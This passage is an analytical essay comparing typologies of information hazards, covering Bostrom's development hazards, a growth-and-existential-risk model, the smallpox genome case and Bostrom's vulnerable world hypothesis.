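A leading country could answer that steady discoveries will keep it a few steps ahead, and Bostrom accepts that this is sometimes right. His argument applies best to a country whose lead is already comfortable. A country that is behind, or unsure whether it is ahead, has much more to gain from speed. The Manhattan Project scientists were in that position, since they believed Germany might beat them.

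Bostrom discusses this under adversarial risks, but it fits awkwardly there. He says the leader may do better to slow down even when the new weapons wouldn't benefit its enemies more than itself. In that case the enemy becomes stronger, which satisfies his definition of an enemy hazard, but not stronger relative to the leader, which he requires when he later separates adversarial risks from development hazards. The removal test supports his placement, because without the enemy there would be no war. Still, the harm comes largely from both sides having more destructive weapons, which is also the main worry about a development hazard.

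### Why a data hazard can also be a development hazard

Bostrom's typology puts data hazards and development hazards on different lists, so one disclosure can be both. Fermi's measurement of carbon was specific data. Publishing it could have helped Germany build a reactor (an enemy hazard) and would have brought reactors and bombs closer for everyone else (a development hazard). The bombing of Hiroshima proved to every government that such a weapon worked, which made it an idea hazard by its form, regardless of what any government then did with the knowledge.

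Progress in a field usually spreads in several forms at once. A biologist may download a genome, pick up a general strategy at a conference and copy the working habits of a successful laboratory. The transfer modes help identify what somebody could withhold, such as the genome but probably not the strategy. Whether withholding something would prevent much harm also depends on who would have used it and what for.

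### Can a whole field be an information hazard?

One could object that a development hazard isn't really an information hazard, because progress in a field is not a piece of information that anyone spreads. Part of what makes a field dangerous is also equipment and skill rather than information. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, is a physical object, and using it well takes some manual skill.

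Bostrom replies that innovation and economic development arise from accumulated information, ideas and insights. His definition doesn't require the information to come in one item or from one source. Bioweapons engineers would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, so the danger may exist only once somebody combines results that were harmless separately. A typology that covered only single disclosures would miss such dangers.

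The reply works for knowledge but is weaker for machines and money. When the price of DNA synthesis falls because a factory has expanded, calling the result an information hazard applies the term too broadly. It seems fairer to say that development hazards overlap heavily with information hazards, because most new technology depends on new knowledge.

One scientist can't stop a field, and publishing one paper may bring a dangerous capability forward by only a month. The harm from that paper is then roughly the harm of having the capability a month earlier. A funder who supports hundreds of laboratories, or a government that can tax or subsidize a whole industry, may change when the capability arrives by several years. Development hazards therefore matter more to people who control the pace of research than to most individual scientists. Whether those people should slow research depends on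 how an earlier arrival affects the total risk.

### Does economic growth raise or lower total risk?

If economic growth speeds up every field, including the dangerous ones, then it is a development hazard. Bostrom accepts this and names economic development when he introduces the category. A critic could say that a category covering both engineered smallpox and a rise in national income is too broad to be useful. One reply is that calling growth a hazard doesn't commit anyone to slowing it, since growth could raise the risk in some years and still lower it overall.

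Aschenbrenner (2019) worked out this possibility in the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. The latest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) is dated 23 December 2025, but the equations below are from the version completed a year earlier (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024).

Their central quantity is the hazard rate, the probability per year that humanity causes its own extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the total risk, X, and the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X). X can be greater than one, so it is not a probability. If the hazard rate never falls toward zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. For example, a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving for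 a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and civilization passes through every level in order. If civilization moves through a dangerous stretch twice as fast, it spends half as long there and so faces half the total risk from that stretch, even if the yearly risk rises sooner. But this version gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will ever be safe.

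The fuller version supplies a reason by letting society pay for safety:

δ(t) = δ̄ · A(t)^α · x(t)^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| δ(t) | Hazard rate at time t | About 0.1 per cent a year today |
| δ̄ | A positive constant that sets the overall scale of the risk | 0.00012 |
| A(t) | Level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume | 2 at the start, growing by 2 per cent a year |
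| x(t) | Fraction of this potential that society actually consumes, between 0 and 1, with the rest given up for safety | Chosen by a planner |
| α | Approximate percentage rise in the hazard rate when technology rises by 1 per cent and x stays the same | 1 |
| β | Approximate percentage rise in the hazard rate when x rises by 1 per cent and technology stays the same | 2 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner require α to be positive, so that more advanced technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. They also require β to be greater than 1, so that each further sacrifice for safety achieves less than the one before, and greater than α, so that society can use the gains from growth to become safer. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves, and with the values in the table the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², or one half.

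An imaginary planner chooses x to maximize people's expected welfare, giving less weight to the distant future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner cuts x faster and faster relative to the danger, and the hazard rate eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution.

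The fall is quick enough to make survival possible only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer. The parameter γ measures how fast that value falls, and it has to be greater than 1. The paper uses 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. If γ is 1 or less, even the best policy eventually leads to catastrophe, and if it is less than 1, faster growth can bring the expected date forward.

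The example begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump of ten years' worth of technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the authors chose some inputs to match an existing estimate of today's risk and others to make the curve easy to see. They also acknowledge that the example is unappealing in one respect, since the planner sacrifices nothing for safety until the hazard rate peaks.

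Under these assumptions, faster growth lowers total risk whenever survival is possible. The result depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is A(t) · x(t), and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Their result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, so it doesn't support speeding up the tools for engineering pathogens while vaccines advance at their old pace.

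Another way for growth to add risk is for the danger to lie in the act of invention. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the model, one commenter imagined halting growth for a thousand years. The commenter expected the hazard rate to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers, whereas in the model it would stay where it was. The 2024 text deals with this by adding a term for the speed of technological progress, Ȧ(t):

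δ(t) = δ̄ · A(t)^α · Ȧ(t)^ζ · x(t)^β

The new exponent, ζ, measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress. If policy is fixed and ζ equals 1, speed does not change the total risk, because a risky experiment is just as risky this year as next. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is less than 1 and raises it if ζ is greater than 1. If ζ equals 2, doubling the speed makes the hazard rate four times as high for half as long, so the risk from that stretch of technology doubles.

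A good planner would respond to the added danger by spending more on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values used above. The threshold is this high partly because the model assumes that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. That assumption suits wastewater monitoring, which can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, but not protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. The paper acknowledges that speed could raise or lower the risk in other plausible models.

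Existing dangers favor faster growth, while the dangers of invention favor slower growth. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes its passage on the case where the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

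Suppose that technology advances at speed g and that the hazard rate is s + cg², where s is the yearly risk from existing technology and c measures the risk from new experiments. Advancing technology by an amount L takes L/g years, so the total risk along the way is L(s/g + cg), which is lowest when g = √(s/c). If existing technology were safe, s would be zero and so would the safest speed. If s is positive, going either slower or faster than the safest speed increases the total risk. Nobody has good measurements of s or c, so we can't reliably calculate that speed.

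The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized an earlier version of the model, though he considers it the best argument that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils". According to *Summary*, a forum post about his work, he objects that the model blames consumption for existential risk, when technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying dangers. He also doubts that more safety work would be enough to control those dangers, and that real governments behave optimally.

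Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model withstands the criticism of its predecessor, and in the new model technology does raise the hazard rate directly. But by making β greater than α, they still assume that a growing society can afford enough safety, which is much of what Thorstad doubts. If β were no greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference. They concede that policy may be far from optimal, but argue that only a severe and lasting policy failure would make slower growth safer.

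Such a failure is easy to imagine in a real arms race, where each side might refuse to sacrifice anything for safety however rich it became. Faster growth could then add to the total risk. The model excludes this rivalry because a single planner makes every decision, so no government has to fear that another will skip precautions and pull ahead. It is therefore a model of development hazards in a pure form.

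The critic is therefore right that the label is of very little use when applied to growth in general, because it is uncertain whether growth raises or lowers total risk. It is more useful for a narrower field such as DNA synthesis, where researchers can name the capability and describe how it might lead to disaster.

### Does the label say anything about net harm?

Even when a field is narrow, calling it a development hazard doesn't establish whether its harm outweighs its good, and the same is true of other information hazards. Bostrom's list includes the reduction of infant mortality, which hardly anyone would want to reverse.

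Deciding whether something is a development hazard requires comparing it with what would happen otherwise, and technological stagnation has dangers too. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, calls the choice between development and stagnation a "risk-risk tradeoff" and leaves open whether it is safest to speed up, slow down or favor some technologies over others.

The label can still affect a decision, because development hazards and enemy hazards often call for different responses. A country that fears only its enemy's bomb can protect itself by keeping secrets from that enemy or by building its own bomb first. Neither step removes the danger that the weapon will spread or go off by accident, and building it first brings that danger sooner. The Manhattan Project scientists who feared Hitler had a reason to hurry, but hurrying did not address what other governments would do with the bomb after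 the war.

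## What do other classifications of dangerous information change?

Bostrom's two lists have thirty-three entries between them, a lot to go through before submitting a paper or joining an online discussion. William Bradshaw (2020), in *Information hazards: a very simple typology*, notes that everyone who looks into the subject seems to develop their own typology, and that Bostrom's list is incomplete. Bradshaw wanted a typology that was easy to remember and kept attention on how a given piece of information might do harm.

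Other writers had different reasons for making new classifications. In *Bioinfohazards* (2019), Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that people worried about engineered pandemics were shutting down discussions by saying "info hazard", then could not explain why because the explanation might be hazardous too. They wanted concrete categories that would help people judge which conversations were worth having. Aird, who had clarified Bostrom's definition for Convergence Analysis, wanted to show how information hazards relate to other ways well-meant work can backfire.

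### Three types instead of thirty

Bradshaw's first type, the capability hazard, is information that gives other people new or better means to harm you or what you value. They may cause that harm deliberately or carelessly, or only threaten it, as a blackmailer does. Bradshaw's examples include instructions for building nuclear weapons, most of the information that worries biosecurity researchers, and Blaze's master-key method.

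A direct hazard harms the person who has the information, by making them suffer or by making it harder for them to reach their goals. Examples include news of a loved one's unpleasant death, or political news that a reader finds very distracting but can do nothing about.

Bradshaw's "mindset hazard" is true information that combines with someone's other beliefs or biases and motivates them to act badly. This is close to Bostrom's ideological hazard. Bostrom also uses the term "mindset hazard", but for a change of attitude that is bad for the person who undergoes it. Bradshaw would presumably call that a direct hazard.

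Bradshaw adapted these types from conversations and shared documents with Anders Sandberg, a co-author of Lewis and colleagues' paper on biotechnology. Sandberg gave his own version in a 2020 lecture, which Liu and Writer summarize for an educational video in *Can knowledge hurt you*. Two of his three types harm the knower. A direct information hazard is harmful by nature, while a "state of mind" hazard is harmful only under some further condition, as when a spoiler hurts only someone who wants to read the end of the book. The third type, the external information hazard, lets someone cause harm more generally, through malice or incompetence. Liu and Writer's example is a simpler method of making fentanyl, which someone published anonymously online in the 1990s and illegal laboratories then used.

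Bradshaw's capability hazard is much the same as Sandberg's external hazard. But Bradshaw counts spoilers as direct hazards too, which leaves a category free for information that makes people behave worse toward others. This seems an improvement for anyone concerned with large-scale harm, because a true fact that turns people against their neighbors can do far more damage than a spoiler.

Bradshaw admits that the three types overlap. Information that makes someone act irrationally is likely to hurt that person and others, so it is both a direct hazard and a mindset hazard. Either kind can also be a capability hazard, because an enemy who has the information can hurt you by telling you or your allies. Even the difference between enabling people to do harm and motivating them to isn't always clear. Still, Bradshaw thinks that people who worry about a real piece of information are mostly worried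 about one of the three types.

The term "mindset hazard" also invites dispute, because it implies both that the information is true and that the actions it prompts are bad. Bradshaw expects people who take those actions to deny that they are bad, and many people who agree that they are bad to deny that the information is true. One frequently claimed example is the fact that HIV does not pass easily between people. Someone who takes more risks after learning this may see nothing wrong with doing so, while someone who disapproves of the risks may prefer to doubt the fact. The label is therefore a poor way to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree, though such disputes don't prove it wrong.

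Capability hazards are the easier of the two socially dangerous types to discuss, because people who disagree about politics can more easily agree that instructions for a bomb help someone build one. They also include most of the cases that could threaten humanity. The typology is of limited use for existential risk research because it puts a lethal pathogen in the same category as a nuclear weapon and a burglar's trick. It does separate the pathogen from a spoiler, but people were unlikely to confuse those two.

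### Ideas, details and the people who receive them

Crawford and colleagues divide this large category further, though only for biology. They sort information into four combinations, based on whether it is a conceptual idea or a set of implementation details and whether it reaches a bad actor or a careless one.

Information may give a bad actor an idea he didn't have. In an example invented by Crawford and colleagues, a researcher publishes a paper on weaknesses in a country's water supply, and terrorists read it and decide to attack. Crawford's team thinks such ideas are especially likely to come from researchers, who probably far outnumber the people interested in bioterrorism and are often better educated or more creative.

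An idea can also reach a careless actor, someone who doesn't realize or doesn't care what damage it could do. This person may have good motives. In a variation on the water supply example, the first researcher deliberately leaves out the methods, but a second researcher, who also wants to prevent an attack, works them out and publishes them. When many people can each release the same information on their own, the least cautious of them effectively decides whether it becomes public.

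Their real-world example is a rabbit disease that began to spread through New Zealand in 1997. The government had refused to approve it for pest control, and the authorities believe farmers smuggled it in and released it anyway. The case is good evidence that individuals will sometimes defy an official refusal. It is weaker evidence that spreading an idea is dangerous, since Australia was already using the disease and organizations had openly applied to use it in New Zealand.

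Details matter to bad actors who already have the idea but don't know how to carry it out. Careless actors can also misuse details, and Crawford and colleagues expect more careless actors as laboratory equipment gets cheaper and reaches people who never learned safety procedures. Someone with no plan to use the details may also spread them. For example, a researcher might tell a journalist about a disease so that pet owners can protect themselves, and the journalist might publicize the methods to give the researcher credit.

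Crawford and colleagues add two categories that don't fit the grid. In the first, later advances make harmless information dangerous. They suggest asking whether information could become dangerous in five, ten or a hundred years, and weighing that against how useful it is and how soon it would become public anyway. This change over time would work better as a third dimension than as a fifth category, because information in any of the four combinations can be harmless now and dangerous later.

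The second, "idea inoculation", occurs when people meet a bad version of a good idea first and then dismiss the good version too. For example, if the first people to propose limits on publishing risky research have little standing, others may still see the proposal as disreputable after someone makes a better case for it. The harm is that a protective measure fails to catch on, even though nobody gains a weapon.

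Crawford and colleagues relate idea inoculation to Bostrom's attention and knowing-too-much hazards, but it seems closer to his signaling hazard, in which serious academics avoid a topic because it attracts cranks. Some cases fall outside his definition of information hazards, which covers only true information. In one of their examples, a biologist promises a huge advance within two years and turns out to be a fraud, and funders then avoid the whole field. The damage started with a false promise, although the later news of his fraud was true.

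### Information hazards among other side effects

Aird's map starts from the effects of an action. It divides them into good and bad, as judged by the analyst, and into intended and unintended, depending on whether the person acting meant to cause them. A terrorist's killings are therefore bad and intended, even if the terrorist thinks they are good.

A downside risk is, roughly, the possibility of an unintended bad effect from something that is good overall or that someone expected to be good. It does not have to involve information. For example, a charitable project can do harm by diverting money from a better one. Some information hazards are downside risks, but others are not. If scientists design a weapon for their own army to use, the deaths it causes are intended and therefore not a downside in this sense, but the design is still an information hazard.

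Aird gives the example of a computer scientist who decides to work on AI safety. The intended benefits are progress on safety and a salary large enough to donate from, and interesting conversations are an unintended benefit. But the research might also produce insights that make AI more capable in general, including unsafe AI. Aird classifies this as an information hazard that could make the career choice harmful on balance.

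The map's main strength is that it shows benefits beside harms, which none of the other schemes requires. But it doesn't help people find the harms, because someone has to think of an effect before placing it on the map. The division by intention is also unclear in some cases. A government that builds a surveillance system to reduce existential risk might foresee that the system could lead to totalitarianism and go ahead anyway. Aird would call that result unintended even though the government anticipated it, but concedes that such cases are debatable.

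### The smallpox genome

Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected. In 1980, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that it no longer circulated and that vaccination could stop. Scientists still wanted to know how the virus had defeated the immune system so thoroughly, and how likely related viruses were to become a similar threat. They sequenced its genome and published the result in 1994. According to an article from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, nobody could have made the virus from its sequence at the time, because the technology for reading DNA was far ahead of the technology for writing it.

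DNA synthesis then improved quickly and spread around the world. In 2015, a group of experts advising WHO concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016), the group expected recreating the virus to become easier and cheaper, and thought it might become possible in small laboratories with inadequate safety and security.

The published sequence was the same in 2015 as in 1994, but it had become more dangerous because other people could do more with it. The public had also become easier to harm. When START published its article, almost nobody under 45 had received the vaccine, most older people had little or no immunity left, and only a few countries had enough vaccine to limit an outbreak. A hazard can grow because attackers become more capable or because defenses weaken, and a reviewer who studied only the text of a paper would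 not foresee either change.

Each of the four schemes highlights a different aspect of this case. Bostrom's lists classify the sequence as a data hazard because of its form, and he discusses the growing ability to use it separately, under development hazards. His lists don't distinguish an attack from an accident. Bradshaw's typology quickly and correctly classifies the sequence as a capability hazard, and it covers both malice and carelessness. But that label doesn't show how the hazard changed over time, since in 1994 the sequence gave nobody the ability to make the virus.

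Crawford and colleagues use the genome as an example of two risks of sharing, details that reach bad actors and later advances. It could also fit a third category, details that reach careless actors, because the WHO group recommended stricter rules partly to reduce the risk of a laboratory accident. On Aird's map, a new epidemic would be an unintended effect of publishing the genome, opposite the medical knowledge the scientists wanted. If an attacker caused the epidemic, though, it would be an intended effect of the attack, so the same deaths can appear in two places depending on whose action is being analyzed.

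None of the schemes measures how much of the danger is due to publication. In a given year, the part due to publication is the chance of an outbreak with the sequence public minus the chance if the scientists had kept it private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first chance is 3 in 10,000 and the second is 1 in 10,000, so publication adds 2 in 10,000. If both chances later rise to 5 in 10,000 because someone else would have published the sequence by then, the danger is greater but the original publication no longer adds to it. The total danger added by publication is the sum of these yearly differences.

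Nobody knows these numbers for smallpox. START calls the chance of its return unknown and perhaps unknowable. It calls the benefits of the research "immense and measurable" but gives no measurement. It expects that a poll today on whether scientists should have sequenced the virus would still divide opinion. It also says that nobody in the 1990s foresaw how accessible the virus would become. That makes the decision to sequence it easier to excuse, but someone could still have asked how long DNA synthesis would lag behind sequencing.

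The live virus is under much tighter control than the sequence. Only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, are authorized to hold it. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page reports that in 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping these stocks and that it plans another review by 2029. The Assembly could still decide to destroy the stocks, but it can't destroy the sequence. This is the shift Lewis and colleagues describe, in which security concerns increasingly center on biological information rather than materials.

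Published genomes now also serve as training data for AI models that generate DNA sequences. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the model then performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The data remain available for other models, however, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that high-risk data cannot be recalled once they are on the open web. It reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data, similar to those on sensitive health records, with most data staying open. Such controls can do much more for unpublished data than for the smallpox genome, which is already public.

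### What the schemes sort on

| Scheme | What it sorts on | Do the categories exclude one another? | Does carelessness count? | Where a development hazard would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Form of transfer, and kind of harm | No, one disclosure can fall under several on each list | Yes, mainly as accidents under development hazards | A category of its own |
| Bradshaw | Whether information enables harm, hurts the knower or motivates bad actions | No, but one type usually dominates | Yes, under capability hazards | Mostly under capability hazards |
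| Crawford and colleagues | Level of detail and type of recipient, plus two extra categories | No, the smallpox genome appears under two | Yes, as half of the main grid | Partly under later advances |
| Aird | Whether an effect is good, and whether the actor intended it | Yes for a single effect, apart from disputed cases, but one action can have all four kinds | Only as one source of unintended harm | Mostly among unintended bad effects |

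The shorter schemes cover carelessness better. In Bostrom's typology, accidents with dangerous technology become prominent only in the last category, whereas Bradshaw and Crawford and colleagues include careless people from the start. But only Bostrom's scheme includes harm from the progress of a whole field.

### What is lost when a development hazard becomes a capability hazard

Bradshaw's typology has no development hazard, and most of what Bostrom calls development hazards would become capability hazards. Engineered pathogens fit well, since they do harm by giving people new abilities. But Bradshaw defines a capability hazard by what other actors could do to you, so the category leaves out the new ways progress gives you to harm yourself. A government that considered only what its rivals could do with nuclear physics would overlook accidents with its own bombs and its own decisions to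 use them.

Merging the categories also hides the difference between danger from a particular rival and danger from almost anyone, even though these dangers often require different responses.

Some development hazards, such as overpopulation after a fall in infant mortality, fit none of Bradshaw's types because nobody has misused anything, either deliberately or carelessly. This omission may not matter much, since the label was of little use for such broad cases.

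The most serious loss concerns dangers that no single discovery creates, because Bradshaw's typology applies to one piece of information at a time. In 1994, neither the smallpox sequence nor the existing methods of writing DNA enabled anyone to recreate the virus. The ability came from combining the sequence with years of later work by people who mostly had other purposes. A reviewer who judged each paper separately by what it would enable a reader to do could have approved them all.

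Crawford and colleagues nearly added two categories for such cases. The first was for useful ideas that lead capable people to catastrophe once the ideas attract enough attention and funding. Their best example was the pace of investment in AI. The second was for harmless ideas that become dangerous when someone takes them a few logical steps further. They thought both categories were important but too abstract for a guide built on concrete examples.

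Omitting such categories matters more to funders than to a researcher writing a single paper. A funder of DNA synthesis in the 1990s could have affected how soon old publications became dangerous, but might not have found a capability hazard in any single grant.

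## How are dangerous technologies themselves classified?

Schemes that classify information give only indirect help to someone judging a technology, such as a funder of DNA synthesis. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom instead asks what properties would let an invention devastate the civilization that makes it, and he sorts the possibilities into four types.

### The urn of inventions

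Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black ones so far, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People can't un-invent a technology, so they could not put a black ball back in the urn.

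The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

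The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, the world can't reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have diverse motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

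Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

Devastation on this scale could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. A technology can therefore belong to one of Bostrom's four types without posing an existential risk. He chose this threshold because he wants to know when a danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to intrusive surveillance or world government. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes.

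Bostrom uses the word "technology" very broadly, to cover scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. One of his imagined black balls is a financial mechanism that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger. Because a bare idea could be a black ball, the scheme stays close to information hazards, but the broad definition also means that almost anything people can copy and use could count as a technology.

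### How easy does mass destruction have to be?

In a type 1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", an imagined nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. One bomber could not devastate civilization, but hundreds acting separately could, by each destroying a city.

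For example, if 100 million people could use a weapon, one in 100,000 of them were willing to use it, and each willing person attacked once, there would be 1,000 attacks. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, the 15 per cent threshold is roughly 1.25 billion deaths, so the attacks would reach it if they killed an average of 1.25 million people each.

The answer depends heavily on how many people are willing to attack. If one person in a million is willing, there are 100 attacks and 125 million deaths, about 1.5 per cent of humanity and far below the threshold. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, but nobody has measured this.

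Suppose instead that one release of a pathogen would kill 1.25 billion people, so a single attack would cause devastation. If 300,000 people are able to carry it out and one in 100,000 is willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 95 per cent. The pathogen can be over 300 times less accessible than the bomb and still make devastation extremely likely.

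Bostrom also compares two weapons that a team of five semi-skilled people might make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and civilization might not count as vulnerable. If it were a pathogen that can kill billions, he expects civilization would be destroyed within a few years, because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already sought such weapons. Neither group came close to causing mass destruction, but the technology he imagines would have been within their reach.

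These calculations leave out how people would respond. After the first few attacks, governments would crack down, which might prevent many of the rest. But the first attack could also inspire imitators, as Bostrom expects.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. For example, if a million people are willing and the number required is between one and a million, with every tenfold range equally likely, then halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if more than 500,000 are required. The chance of that is log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5 per cent.

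### When ordinary motives are enough

A technology can also be dangerous when only two governments have it. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could be reasonably sure that some of their nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. Before that, American war plans had leaned much more toward a preemptive strike in a crisis.

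In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario he calls "safe first strike". He imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and that missile launches had been very hard to detect. The side that struck first would have destroyed the other and survived relatively unharmed, or might have believed it would. Fear alone could then have started a war that neither side wanted. The incentive could also be profit, for example if new technology made conquered land much more valuable.

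In a type 2b vulnerability, many people have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No individual driver or factory owner could cause this devastation alone or would want to.

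A small incentive may be enough. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If people became so altruistic that tempting half of them required a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1, that change would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

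Rare and extreme motives cause the trouble in easy nukes. In the other two scenarios, perfectly normal people and governments would do the damage.

### Castle Bravo and accidents nobody foresees

In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated it would not. The first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. When physicists wrote up the calculations in 1946, they still thought further work was highly desirable because the calculations were complex.

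Another calculation was badly wrong in 1954, when the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb in the Castle Bravo test. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb released 15. They had assumed that only lithium-6, one of the two main isotopes of lithium, would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

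The actual yield was almost twice the top of the scientists' range. The range allowed for errors in their calculations but not for a reaction they had left out, so even a careful margin of error gives limited reassurance about a new technology. Bostrom points out that if the atmosphere could have caught fire, and physicists had missed this as easily as they missed the role of lithium-7, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

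A type 0 vulnerability is a technology whose hidden risk makes accidental devastation the default outcome of discovering it. Bostrom's clearest example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible. Bostrom thinks a flaw in their analysis is a much more likely cause of such a disaster than extraordinarily bad luck.

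The same accident can fall under type 0 or type 2a in Bostrom's classification, depending on what people knew and why they went ahead. Type 0 is for cases in which even well-coordinated people would have proceeded because they wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the costs. Suppose instead that the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would call this type 2a, because rivalry pushed them into a risk they would rather have avoided.

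### How the types relate to development hazards and adversarial risks

The test of imagining the rival gone, which separates development hazards from adversarial risks, works for most of the types.

| Type | Scenario | Who does the damage | Why they do it | Closest category in the 2011 typology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people who are able to | Rare destructive motives | Development hazard |
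| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Fear of a rival, or gain | Adversarial risk once the rivals exist, development hazard before that |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people, each doing a little | Convenience or profit | Development hazard |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible researchers | They don't know about the danger | Development hazard |

The danger of a safe first strike depends on having a rival, but a technology that favors striking first may help both sides equally. Bostrom's argument for slowing military research is awkward in the same way.

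The types also differ in how much secrecy might help. It is most useful against easy nukes, because the danger grows with the number of people who know the method. Even there, Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, since others can rediscover hidden knowledge. Secrecy does little about worse global warming, because everyone already knows how to burn coal. In type 0, the danger comes from people knowing too little, and a published warning about lithium-7 would have made Castle Bravo safer.

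### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) praised Bostrom's thinking but doubted that the world was moving toward anything like easy nukes. People often warned that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but Hanson had never seen a data series that showed this trend. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

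This is useful evidence against a steady rise up to 2018, and anyone who claims there was one needs data to show it. It is weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive suddenly. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that the American admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off and was sure of it. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but he could not have inferred anything about fission from what he knew about ordinary explosives.

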